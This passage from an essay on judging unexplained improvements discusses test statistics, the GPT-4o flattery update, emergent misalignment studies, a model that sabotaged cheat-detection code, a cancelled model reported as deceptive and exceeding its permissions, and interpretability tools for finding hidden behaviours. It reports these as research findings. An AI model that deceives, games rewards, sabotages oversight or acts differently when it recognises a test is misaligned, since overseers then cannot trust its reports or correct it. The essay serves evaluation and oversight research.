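Unexplained changes tend to come from more extensive searches. A repair tool may try thousands of patches, while a programmer tries a few. Wu and colleagues cite a study of two repair tools in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the tools could choose from a larger range of patches, they found fewer correct repairs, because they often found a wrong patch that passed the tests before they reached a correct one. A programmer who tried thousands of patches against the same tests would face some of the same risk, even with a good reason for each patch. None of the comparisons gives explained and unexplained changes the same number of attempts.

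The quality of the tests matters at least as much. The same tools did far better on the students' programs with the instructor's tests than with the generated ones, while the gap between tools and students was too small to detect. Qi and colleagues suggest that tests good enough for human developers may not be good enough for a repair tool, because the tool has so little other information about the program. A developer who sees that a patch removes a security check can reject it even if every test passes. On this view, understanding gives much more protection when the tests are poor than when they are good.

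Researchers also scrutinize machines' work more closely than people's. Studies of AI-written patches often treat the developer's own patch as the right answer, so they can't detect the developer's mistakes. METR, unusually, put human patches through the same blind review, and the reviewers rejected about a third of them. Some of those rejections probably reflected the reviewers' taste. Without the human patches for comparison, METR would have blamed the models for every rejected AI patch.

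The bias can also run the other way. People may test an explained change less because they already believe in it, so its faults take longer to find. American maize breeders had a report of Texas cytoplasm's weakness nine years before the blight and gave it little weight.

Finally, funny failures are more likely to become well known. People retell the story of the evolved oscillator that turned out to be a radio, and researchers have published a collection of such anecdotes about digital evolution. Evolved circuits that worked as intended and ordinary design errors that an engineer corrected the next day are rarely collected this way.

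Suppose that systems found by search and systems designed by people both fail 1% of the time, but that people write about 50% of the failures of searched systems and only 5% of the failures of designed ones. Readers will then come across ten times as many failure stories per searched system as per designed system.

### Is "systematically more" justified?

The claim that unexplained improvements fail systematically more often is justified in one fairly specific situation, when the tests are weak and the search is strong. Changes chosen by tests alone then fail much more often than changes made by competent people who know the system. The repair tools of 2015 are the clearest example. The image networks found by search fit the pattern less well, because part of their weakness came from the search space and the hand-designed networks they were compared with also came from trial and error.

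The evidence does not establish that unexplained improvements generally fail more often than explained ones. No study has varied the explanation while keeping the search, the tests and the scrutiny the same. Smith and colleagues came closest and found no significant difference, but beginners' twenty-line programs are too narrow a basis for concluding that there is none. The medical evidence suggests that what matters is whether an explanation is correct and well supported, and CAST shows how hard that can be to judge in advance.

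## What can testing show about a change nobody can explain?

The comparisons between explained and unexplained changes are too rough to show whether a particular change is safe, so an overseer has to judge it mainly by its test results. Tests can establish an upper limit on how often the new version fails, but that limit is often weaker than people expect and covers only the kinds of failure tested for.

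### What a clean record shows

Suppose a new version of the lesion program sorts 3,000 photographs without a serious mistake, such as putting an obvious melanoma among the lesions that can wait. If the true chance of a serious mistake is p per photograph, the chance of n clean results in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The overseer wants to know how large p could be without making such a clean record very surprising. By convention, she looks for the p at which the chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

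p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the rule of three to bound a failure rate when no test has failed. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about one in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but these tests can't show that. One failure in the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000.

In a clinic that sees 20 patients a day, five days a week, a failure rate of one in 1,000 means a serious mistake about every ten weeks. At the same rate, a chatbot used 100 million times a day could fail 100,000 times a day. To be confident that it would fail no more than 100 times a day, its developer would need three million tests without a failure.

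### Comparing two versions

Often the overseer mainly wants to know whether the new version is worse than the one in use. Say the old version makes a serious mistake on 0.1% of photographs, and she wants to notice if the change has doubled this to 0.2%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, each version needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tests. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. If the versions are equally good, she accepts a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference (5% significance), and if the rate really has doubled, she wants an 80% chance of noticing (80% power). For 0.1% and 0.2%, n is about 23,500. In a trial of that size, the old version would make about 24 serious mistakes and the new one about 47. With 1,000 photographs each, she would expect one mistake against two, which is almost no evidence at all.

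She may need fewer tests if both versions sort the same photographs, because only the ones they sort differently matter. If the new version repeats all of the old one's mistakes and makes as many new ones, about 8,000 shared photographs are enough. If their mistakes are unrelated, using the same photographs doesn't reduce the number of tests she needs.

AI companies can run tests on this scale when a computer does the scoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models did all of the tasks, that is enough to detect a fall in the flag rate from 0.2% to 0.1%.

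### When the bounds hold

These calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, are independent of one another, and were not used to choose the change.

Suppose a tenth of the photographs in real use come from phones, and the program makes a serious mistake on 5% of those. It then fails on one photograph in 200 overall, even if it never fails on a picture from a hospital camera. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Recent language models often identify their input as a possible test and may behave better when they do, so their test results are weaker evidence of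 how they behave in real use.

Tests are not independent if they tend to succeed or fail together. If the 3,000 photographs show only 300 patients, and mistakes depend mostly on the patient's skin, the team has something closer to 300 tests and a bound of 1%. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) derive cautious bounds on the failure rate that allow for an overseer's doubt about whether tests are independent.

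The third assumption fails if the team uses the tests to pick a winner, because the winner's curse applies to failures as well as gains. Suppose 100 candidates each make a serious mistake on one photograph in 750. Any one of them has less than a 2% chance of sorting 3,000 photographs without a serious mistake, but there is an 84% chance that at least one will. If the team picks that one and reports its perfect record, the overseer will calculate an upper bound of one in 1,000, which is lower than the true rate of one in 750.

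### Failures too rare to test for

Some systems have to fail much less often than once in 1,000 uses. A common target for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that this target still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software to this kind of standard. They assumed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or an average of about ten billion hours between failures. A tester running one copy of the system would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would be 114 years.

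Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because each remaining bug tends to cause failures less often than the ones already fixed. Butler and Finelli discuss an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs after its programmers had removed one bug, and on less than 0.1% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini describe a real military-style command and control system whose testers ran it for nearly 12 times as long, but increased the average time between failures by a factor of less than four.

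An engineer might try to get around this by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. How well this works depends on how often the versions fail together. If each version failed once in a million uses, and their failures were unrelated, two of three versions would almost never fail together. But in a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than unrelated failures would. Some inputs are hard for everybody, so different people make mistakes on the same ones.

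Littlewood and Strigini conclude that if all you know about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run for the same time again before it fails. Someone who wants a 50% chance of a million hours without failure must therefore either test for a million hours or have some other good reason for confidence. If they test for only 1,000 hours, nearly all of their confidence has to come from that other reason.

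Regulators have responded to these limits in different ways. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed to be safer had to add separate protection. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for systems at its strictest level, but acknowledges that tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

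All of this applies to carefully designed software as much as to systems found by blind search. Nobody can confirm a one-in-a-billion failure rate with a few thousand tests, however well they understand the system.

### When old evidence still counts

An overseer who understands how a change works can have reason to apply old evidence to the changed system. Suppose the old lesion program has sorted a million photographs without a serious mistake, and the team then installs a faster routine for opening image files. If the team can show that the new routine always produces the same pixels as the old one, nearly all of the old record still applies. If the team installs combination 37 instead, the new network may treat any photograph differently. Without knowing why combination 37 works, the overseer can't tell which of the million old results still hold, and has to rely mostly on tests of the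 new version.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much such a reason is worth. Say the old version has a known failure rate a, and the overseer has confidence c that the new version is no worse. Before any tests of the new version, its expected failure rate could be as high as

1 − c(1 − a)

If a is one in 1,000 and c is 90%, the formula gives about 10%. The figure is so high because the formula allows a 10% chance that the new version is worse than the old one, and makes the worst-case assumption that it would then fail every time.

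A few clean tests rule that out. In one of their examples, the overseer is 90% confident that the new version is no worse and 99% confident that the old one fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Ten clean tests of the new version reduce the worst-case expected failure rate from 11% to about 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to just over 0.1%. After ten clean tests, someone with no earlier evidence could not rule out a failure rate of 26%. But in this example, more testing can't lower the worst case below 0.1% unless the overseer has reason to think the old version failed less often than that.

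Littlewood and colleagues chose these numbers as illustrations and knew of no real case in which anyone had put a figure on such confidence. A wrong explanation can also lead people to rely on old evidence that no longer applies. As they mention, the builders of the Ariane 5 rocket reused a guidance unit that had worked well on Ariane 4 because they believed the new rocket would place no greater demands on it. Ariane 5 flew a different path, with higher horizontal speeds. On its first flight, in 1996, the unit's software failed and the rocket broke up within a minute. The engineers knew what the software did, but had wrongly assumed that those speeds could not occur.

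The problem extends beyond rockets. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that intensive and expensive analyses are "so often wrong" when they conclude that accidents are as improbable as required.

A developer who can't explain how a change works might argue instead that the last ten changes from the same search caused no trouble. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of argument. If n products of a method have all succeeded, and you began with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of trouble is one in 12, assuming the next change is of the same kind as the others.

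### The GPT-4o update

More tests of the same kind would not have stopped OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, because none of them looked for flattery.

The update included a training signal from users' ratings, as well as changes meant to make better use of the model's memory of earlier conversations and of more recent data. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

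The model did well in offline tests and in an A/B test. The offline tests used fixed sets of questions to measure things like mathematics, coding and personality. The A/B test compared the ratings, preferences and habits of a small number of the model's users with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track its progress over time.

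The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them felt vaguely uneasy about this one, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway, and later said this was "the wrong call".

A larger A/B test might only have made the company more confident, since people often like being flattered. A direct test for flattery could have been small. If the model flattered people in one in ten suitable conversations, a test of 30 would have had a 96% chance of including at least one example.

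OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the fault could reach many of them within a few days.

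The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and to publish known limitations even for small updates. The new tests should catch the next flattering model, but they won't catch a fault that nobody has thought of. Testers might notice such a fault if they are free to say that something feels wrong.

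### Side effects far from the training task

The GPT-4o update was supposed to change how the model talked to people, so that was a fairly obvious thing to check. A narrower change can have side effects where few testers would look.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without disclosing them. They then asked the model eight selected questions that had nothing to do with programming, and it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice for someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. Since the researchers picked the questions, the 20% does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

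The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. So the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. That model rarely gave misaligned answers unless the trigger was present. A tester who didn't know the trigger could have asked thousands of questions and seen almost no misaligned answers.

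Other teams soon found the same effect with different data and models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion weights. A team at OpenAI produced the same effect by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers.

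All of these researchers trained their models on deliberately bad examples, which few developers would do. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a case closer to ordinary development. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from the company's own training, where cheating raised its score. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

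A search that rewards specification gaming could therefore do more damage than producing a few false scores. A developer who tested the resulting model only on programming might find that it had improved.

### A release that tests stopped

Tests sometimes stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them.

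OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though people expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly in handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). Kanchwala's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (2026) reports that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

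OpenAI could see that the model had become more deceptive without knowing why, because the existing model gave the company a clear standard of comparison. By then, deception could block a release, whereas in April 2025 OpenAI had mostly just tracked it.

The case is good evidence that tests can catch a serious fault in an otherwise better model if the developer measures the fault and is willing to act on the result. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's tests catch most faults, because outsiders hear about models a company holds back but not about faults its tests miss.

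### Getting more out of tests

A test is stronger if someone other than the developers writes it, keeps it out of the training data and runs it for them. The hidden benchmarks in the August study of AI agents worked much like this, and they are the main reason to believe the agents' gains were real.

A sealed test loses its value if developers can try it as often as they like. Suppose the overseer tells the team only whether each version passed all n tests, and the team may submit up to 20 versions, stopping at the first that passes. To keep the overall risk of a misleading pass at 5%, she has to limit the risk on each attempt to 0.25%. Since ln 0.0025 is about −6, the bound becomes 6/n instead of 3/n, so she needs twice as many tests to get the same bound, a fairly modest increase for 20 attempts. But if she also shows the team which photographs its program got wrong, the team can adjust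 the program to fit them, and the calculation no longer holds.

Testing in new settings helps find faults that depend on the setting. For these faults, the number of settings matters more than the number of tests. If the lesion program works well in ten randomly chosen hospitals, with 300 photographs from each, the team has 3,000 results but only ten hospitals. Up to 26% of other hospitals could still have a problem that none of these ten had. The team would learn more about such problems by testing 30 photographs from each of 100 hospitals.

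Having other people repeat the work also helps. A second team that trains the network from scratch, with its own code and photographs, may find that the gain came from a bug or a lucky seed. But both teams can miss the same problem, as happened with the 27 versions of Knight and Leveson's program. If neither team thinks of phones, they will agree that the program is safe.

Stress tests make rare conditions common to reveal faults in traits that the score leaves out. Suppose one photograph in 10,000 is badly blurred, and the program makes a serious mistake on half of those. A set of 3,000 ordinary photographs would probably contain no badly blurred ones. Testing the program on ten deliberately blurred photographs would have a 99.9% chance of exposing the fault.

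Passing a stress test is weaker evidence of reliability for a program than for a bridge. If a bridge can carry twice its normal load, engineers can be fairly sure it will carry the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually has no single kind of stress comparable to load, because failures come from particular combinations of events. They therefore see stress testing mainly as a way to find bugs. The lesion team can photograph the same mole in dimmer and dimmer light until the program fails, and learn roughly how much light it needs, but the program may still fail in broad daylight on a mole partly covered by a tattoo.

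## Can an improvement be explained after it has been found?

An overseer who knew how the lesion program worked could judge which gaps in its tests were dangerous. The search that found the program didn't show how it worked, so someone would have to figure that out afterwards.

Flint argues in *Search versus design* that people trust a complicated machine because it comes with a story about how it works. The story has to be simple, and accurate enough that relying on it won't lead to surprise or harm. When America's aviation regulator approves a new aircraft, it looks at the manufacturer's account of each subsystem as well as the tests. Engineers build aircraft in a way that makes such accounts possible, but a system found by search need not be built that way.

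Flint's example is a neural network that has learned to sort lists of whole numbers and has passed every test. The tests only cover lists up to some length, and Flint would not trust the network with a longer list when lives were at stake without first examining how it works internally. One reader replied that the network would be a safer choice than a person sorting by hand, as long as the lists stayed like those in the tests.

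Another reply raised a deeper objection, that an explanation added afterwards is not the reason the thing works. An engineer's theory helps determine which beams go into a bridge, but Combination 37 won a contest and would have won it whatever anyone said about it later. Flint answered that an air conditioner doesn't run because of its manual either, yet a true manual is useful even if it was written after the machine was built.

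Flint's answer seems right, because the overseer needs to know when the program will fail, and a true explanation can help her with that no matter when it was written. But a bad theory of bridges tends to produce bad bridges, whereas a bad explanation of combination 37 has no effect on how well it works, so the explanation has to be tested separately.

### What makes a later explanation count

Anyone who explains a result after seeing it can make the explanation fit. The explanation becomes much more believable if it also predicts a new failure or success and someone then tests that prediction. Wortsman and colleagues predicted that a larger model would fail in training, then trained it. The AI agents that credited their gains to mechanisms that contributed little had not tested their explanations this way.

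The prediction also has to be one that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that combination 37 makes the network less sensitive to lighting. A large gain on dim photographs is 90% likely if this explanation is true and 10% likely if it is false. If the gain appears, her confidence in the explanation should rise to 79%. But if the gain were 80% likely even with a false explanation, it should rise only to 33%.

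### Removing parts

Ablation is usually the easiest place to start, but it can give the wrong answer when parts interact. Say the lesion program corrects for brightness in two places and gets 914 photographs right. If the team removes either correction alone, the score stays at 914, so the team might conclude that neither matters. But if it removed both, the score would fall to 890.

If the corrections worked only as a pair, removing either one would lose the whole gain of 24 photographs, so the team might credit the two with 48. A method from game theory, the Shapley value, avoids this double counting. *Search versus design* describes it as a way to divide a prediction among a model's inputs, but it can also divide a gain among components. It averages what each part adds over every order in which the team could add the parts, so each correction gets credit for 12 photographs in both examples.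 The exact calculation requires scoring every combination of parts, or 1,024 versions for ten parts.

Even a perfect ablation only identifies the parts that matter. Researchers can test an explanation of what those parts do by changing the supposed cause directly and measuring the response.

### Batch normalisation and its first explanation

In 2015 Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, which soon became a standard part of neural networks. For each quantity x in a layer, the network calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the current batch of examples, and replaces x with

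γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where training sets γ and β. If two photographs give values of 10 and 20, then μ is 15 and σ is 5, so the values become −1 and 1 before γ and β rescale them.

Networks with batch normalisation trained faster and more reliably. Each layer learns from the output of the layers before it, which keeps changing as those layers learn too. Ioffe and Szegedy called this change internal covariate shift, and thought batch normalisation helped by keeping the mean and spread of each layer's inputs steady. Most researchers accepted this sensible explanation.

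Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by putting the shift back. They trained an ordinary image classifier, one with batch normalisation, and one with batch normalisation followed by random noise whose mean and spread changed at every step. The noise made the layers' inputs less stable than in the ordinary network, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with plain batch normalisation and much better than the ordinary one. Adding the same noise to the ordinary network stopped it from training at all. Unstable inputs can therefore do harm, but batch normalisation's benefit can't come mainly from preventing them.

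The researchers proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. When the loss is smoother, the gradient at one point remains a good guide a little further on, so developers can safely take larger steps. The researchers found that early in training, batch normalisation reduced the change in the gradient along each step by a factor of nearly 100.

If smoothness is what matters, other methods that provide it should help too, even if they don't stabilise the inputs. Santurkar and colleagues tried three. All worked about as well as batch normalisation, and one did better in a simplified type of network. The layers' inputs shifted more with these methods than with no normalisation, so a developer who believed the original explanation would have had no reason to try them.

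The new explanation may be incomplete. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the benefit of batch normalisation to training the length and the direction of the weights separately. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another account, for networks whose signals can skip layers, in which batch normalisation favours the shorter paths at the start of training.

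Developers kept using batch normalisation throughout because they could see that it worked. An overseer who demanded an explanation in 2015 would have received a plausible one and approved a good technique for a reason that later failed when tested. The mistake did little damage, since any developer could train a network with and without batch normalisation and compare the results. It would have mattered more if someone had used the explanation to decide which tests to skip.

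### Detectors that physicists had to decipher

Another way to explain a strange design is to simplify it as far as possible while it still works, then study what is left. Physicists did this with computer-designed detectors for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from events such as black hole collisions. The LIGO observatory detects these waves by using laser light to compare the lengths of two four-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes the arms' relative length by less than the width of a proton.

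In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023; final version in *Physical Review X*, 2025) used a program called Urania to search for better detector layouts. They started from a grid of beam splitters, which divide a beam of light, and put mirrors around each one. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so the program could move from one layout to another by adjusting numbers. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of these adjustable numbers. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours.

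The physicists compared the designs with Voyager, a planned successor to today's detectors, after tuning more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each task. Any design that still outperformed Voyager therefore had a better layout, and at least 50 designs did. For observing the aftermath of neutron star collisions, the best design was 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager on average. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers 4.1³, or about 69, times the volume of space, so it might observe about 69 times as many of these events.

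All of this happened in simulation, and the search exploited weaknesses in the simulator. When the physicists scored designs at too few frequencies, Urania found designs with narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. The physicists had to score designs at 100 frequencies to prevent this.

The early designs were a mess. Rana Adhikari said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that he would have told a student who proposed one, "No, no, that's ridiculous". To simplify the designs, the team set each mirror to let through as much light as possible, or as little, and kept the change if sensitivity barely fell. This showed that most of the lasers were unnecessary.

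With fewer parts left, the physicists could test their ideas about each one. A design for detecting supernovae contains mirrors that weigh ten grams, light enough for the laser beam to push. The team compared it with a simulation in which every mirror was infinitely heavy and so could not move. The mirrors' movement made the signal about 1,000 times stronger and the noise only slightly stronger. In an all-purpose design, a three-kilometre filter sends a little light back to the main instrument. When the team blocked this returning light, sensitivity at 30 Hz fell by a factor of 1.4.

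Quanta Magazine reports that it took months to understand what the program was doing with a three-kilometre addition of this kind. The team concluded that the program was probably using a principle for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

The simplified designs also had a serious fault. The physicists had left thermal noise out of the main search, and they later calculated that it was unacceptably high in designs with very short gaps between mirrors. They raised the minimum gap from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. Knowing what the short gaps were for presumably helped them choose this remedy, but they found the problem only by calculating the noise.

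A related program from Krenn's group proposed a new way to entangle particles of light that had never interacted. Krenn was at first convinced it was wrong, but a mathematical analysis showed that it should work, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University confirmed this in a laboratory experiment.

These are among the best examples of explaining a design after a search has found it, though SciTechDaily reports that scientists still don't fully understand some of the detectors' strategies. It also helped greatly that the physicists knew the equations for every mirror and could simplify a design to a handful of parts. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody knows in advance what any of them does.

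### Comparing two models from the inside

Researchers can sometimes look only for what has changed in a neural network. Model diffing does this by comparing the internal workings of two models, much as programmers compare two versions of a file.

As a language model reads each word, it produces thousands of numbers called activations. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations of both models from one dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. A feature may correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or an attitude. If its contribution has size a in model A and size b in model B, the ratio

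a / (a + b)

is close to 1 for a feature found only in A, and close to one half for a feature the models share.

A standard crosscoder learns mostly shared features, because they help it reconstruct both models' activations at once. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserved some features for each model. They trained their crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama 3.1 8B, made by Meta, and Qwen3 8B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

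One feature reserved for Qwen seemed to represent agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. The researchers turned it up and down, and Qwen's censorship of sensitive Chinese topics changed accordingly. Turning up a Llama feature for American exceptionalism produced claims of American superiority, but turning it down had no effect that the researchers could interpret.

They also tried the method on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two models. It recovered more of the 102 than the standard method but produced more false positives. Nobody has a list of the true differences between Llama and Qwen, so it is unknown how many the method missed there.

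Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing might have caught the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update, but one of their own results gives some reason for doubt. They used another method to find a direction in Llama's activations that makes it flatter people. The closest of the crosscoder's 131,072 features had a similarity of only 0.38 to this direction, where 1 is a perfect match. Someone reading through the features one by one could easily have missed it.

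An unexplained improvement is also likely to change a model far less than Llama differs from Qwen. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning causes. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways a crosscoder can misclassify an old concept as new.

### Asking the model what it learned

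A developer can also ask a language model how training has changed it, but the answers are often wrong. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make them more accurate in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained several hundred copies of a Llama model to have known quirks, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or playing down fire risks. Then they trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that made each copy describe its own quirk in reply to a general question. Developers can attach the same adapter to a new copy whose quirks they don't know.

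The main test used 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests. The models' makers had trained them not to disclose these behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time when the investigator used the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that examines a model's internals.

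The adapter did less well on a model that had something more complicated to hide. Researchers had trained this model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had 52 habits that exploited these biases. Its answers revealed 16 of them with the adapter and two without it. But even with the adapter, none of its answers to 100 questions revealed that the purpose of all 52 was to get higher scores from the reward model.

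The adapter can also make a model report behaviours it doesn't have. Two models deliberately did badly on certain tests, and with the adapter, 33% of their answers mentioned this kind of behaviour. So did 16% of the answers from comparable models that were not deliberately doing badly. The adapter was also much worse at revealing behaviours the model already had before the adapter's training began. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends the approach to changes that nobody implanted on purpose.

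Even a correct report describes what a model does, not why a change raised its score. It can still help an overseer decide what to test. The lesion program only sorts photographs, so it can't answer questions.

### Can a safety decision rest on interpretability?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. Every leading AI company now has a team trying to work out what its own models are doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), though no federal agency or outside group is required to oversee the companies' work.

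Flint takes the most demanding position, that tests alone can justify trust only in simple systems. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, hopes researchers can succeed at interpretability before models become overwhelmingly powerful. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box, though Goodfire sells interpretability and so has a commercial interest in this view.

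Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is much less hopeful. He doubts that any current line of research, including interpretability, will produce highly reliable safety checks for superintelligent systems, and he recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several (Nanda, 2025, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*). His team has since given up trying to understand models completely. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites work on Claude Sonnet in which simply adjusting the model's activations was more effective than complex methods. Nanda also told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", simple classifiers that read one property from a model's activations.

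*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is even more sceptical, arguing that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it.

The results so far fit Nanda's view best. Interpretability can provide good evidence that a model has a fault, especially if changing a feature changes the behaviour as predicted. It provides much weaker evidence that a model has no faults. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and an overseer checks all ten of the investigator's guesses and always recognises a correct one. If the tool succeeds 59% of the time and she finds nothing, the chance that the model is hiding something falls from 10% to about 4%. That helps, but wouldn't be enough if the hidden behaviour could kill people.

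The most sceptical view of interpretability goes too far, because ordinary tests have weaknesses too. As *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* points out, models can already tell when someone is evaluating them. Suppose tests miss 20% of serious faults and interpretability misses 40%. If the misses are unrelated, only 8% of faults get past both. The figure would be higher if both methods tended to miss the same faults, just as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs tended to fail on the same inputs. But a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may still show signs of this in its activations, so there is some reason to expect the two methods to miss different faults.

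### Searching only among readable designs

Developers can avoid some of this work by searching only among designs that people can read. Google did this when it used AlphaEvolve to find a scheduling formula, which also outperformed a neural network.

Flint's essay discusses the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who thinks developers could replace most black-box models with readable ones with little or no loss of accuracy. She argues that when data is limited, many models will score almost as well as the best one, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Her examples include a short list of rules for predicting whether a person will be arrested within two years. The first rule predicts arrest for any man aged 18 to 20. Anyone reading the list can see what is objectionable about that rule, but a neural network might follow the same rule without anybody noticing.

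Flint thinks the real drawback of such models is that they are harder to find, a problem researchers have to solve only once for each type of model. That is plausible for data like age and past arrests, where every number already means something, but less clear for photographs. Rudin has suggested networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of old ones, but their early layers are still opaque.

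A partly readable model can mislead. Mike Wu and colleagues trained medical networks so that a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions, would closely match their outputs. On one task, the tree and the network agreed in only 85–90% of cases, so a doctor who used the tree to understand the network would have mispredicted its output for at least one patient in ten.

Simplifying a design can also make it perform worse. To make their design for detecting neutron star collisions easier to understand, Krenn and colleagues accepted half the sensitivity of the original. A detector with half the range covers one eighth of the volume, so it would miss about seven in eight of the events that the original could observe. By contrast, the AI agents that worked on faults in language models gained little from their more complicated methods. A developer can measure how much performance is lost by running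 the search with and without the simplicity restriction, then comparing the best result from each on a held-out test.

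## On what terms should an unexplained change be approved?

Even when nobody has explained a change, someone has to decide whether people may use it. American lawmakers faced a similar problem in the nineteenth century, when steam boilers kept bursting and engineers could not agree why.

### Steam boilers

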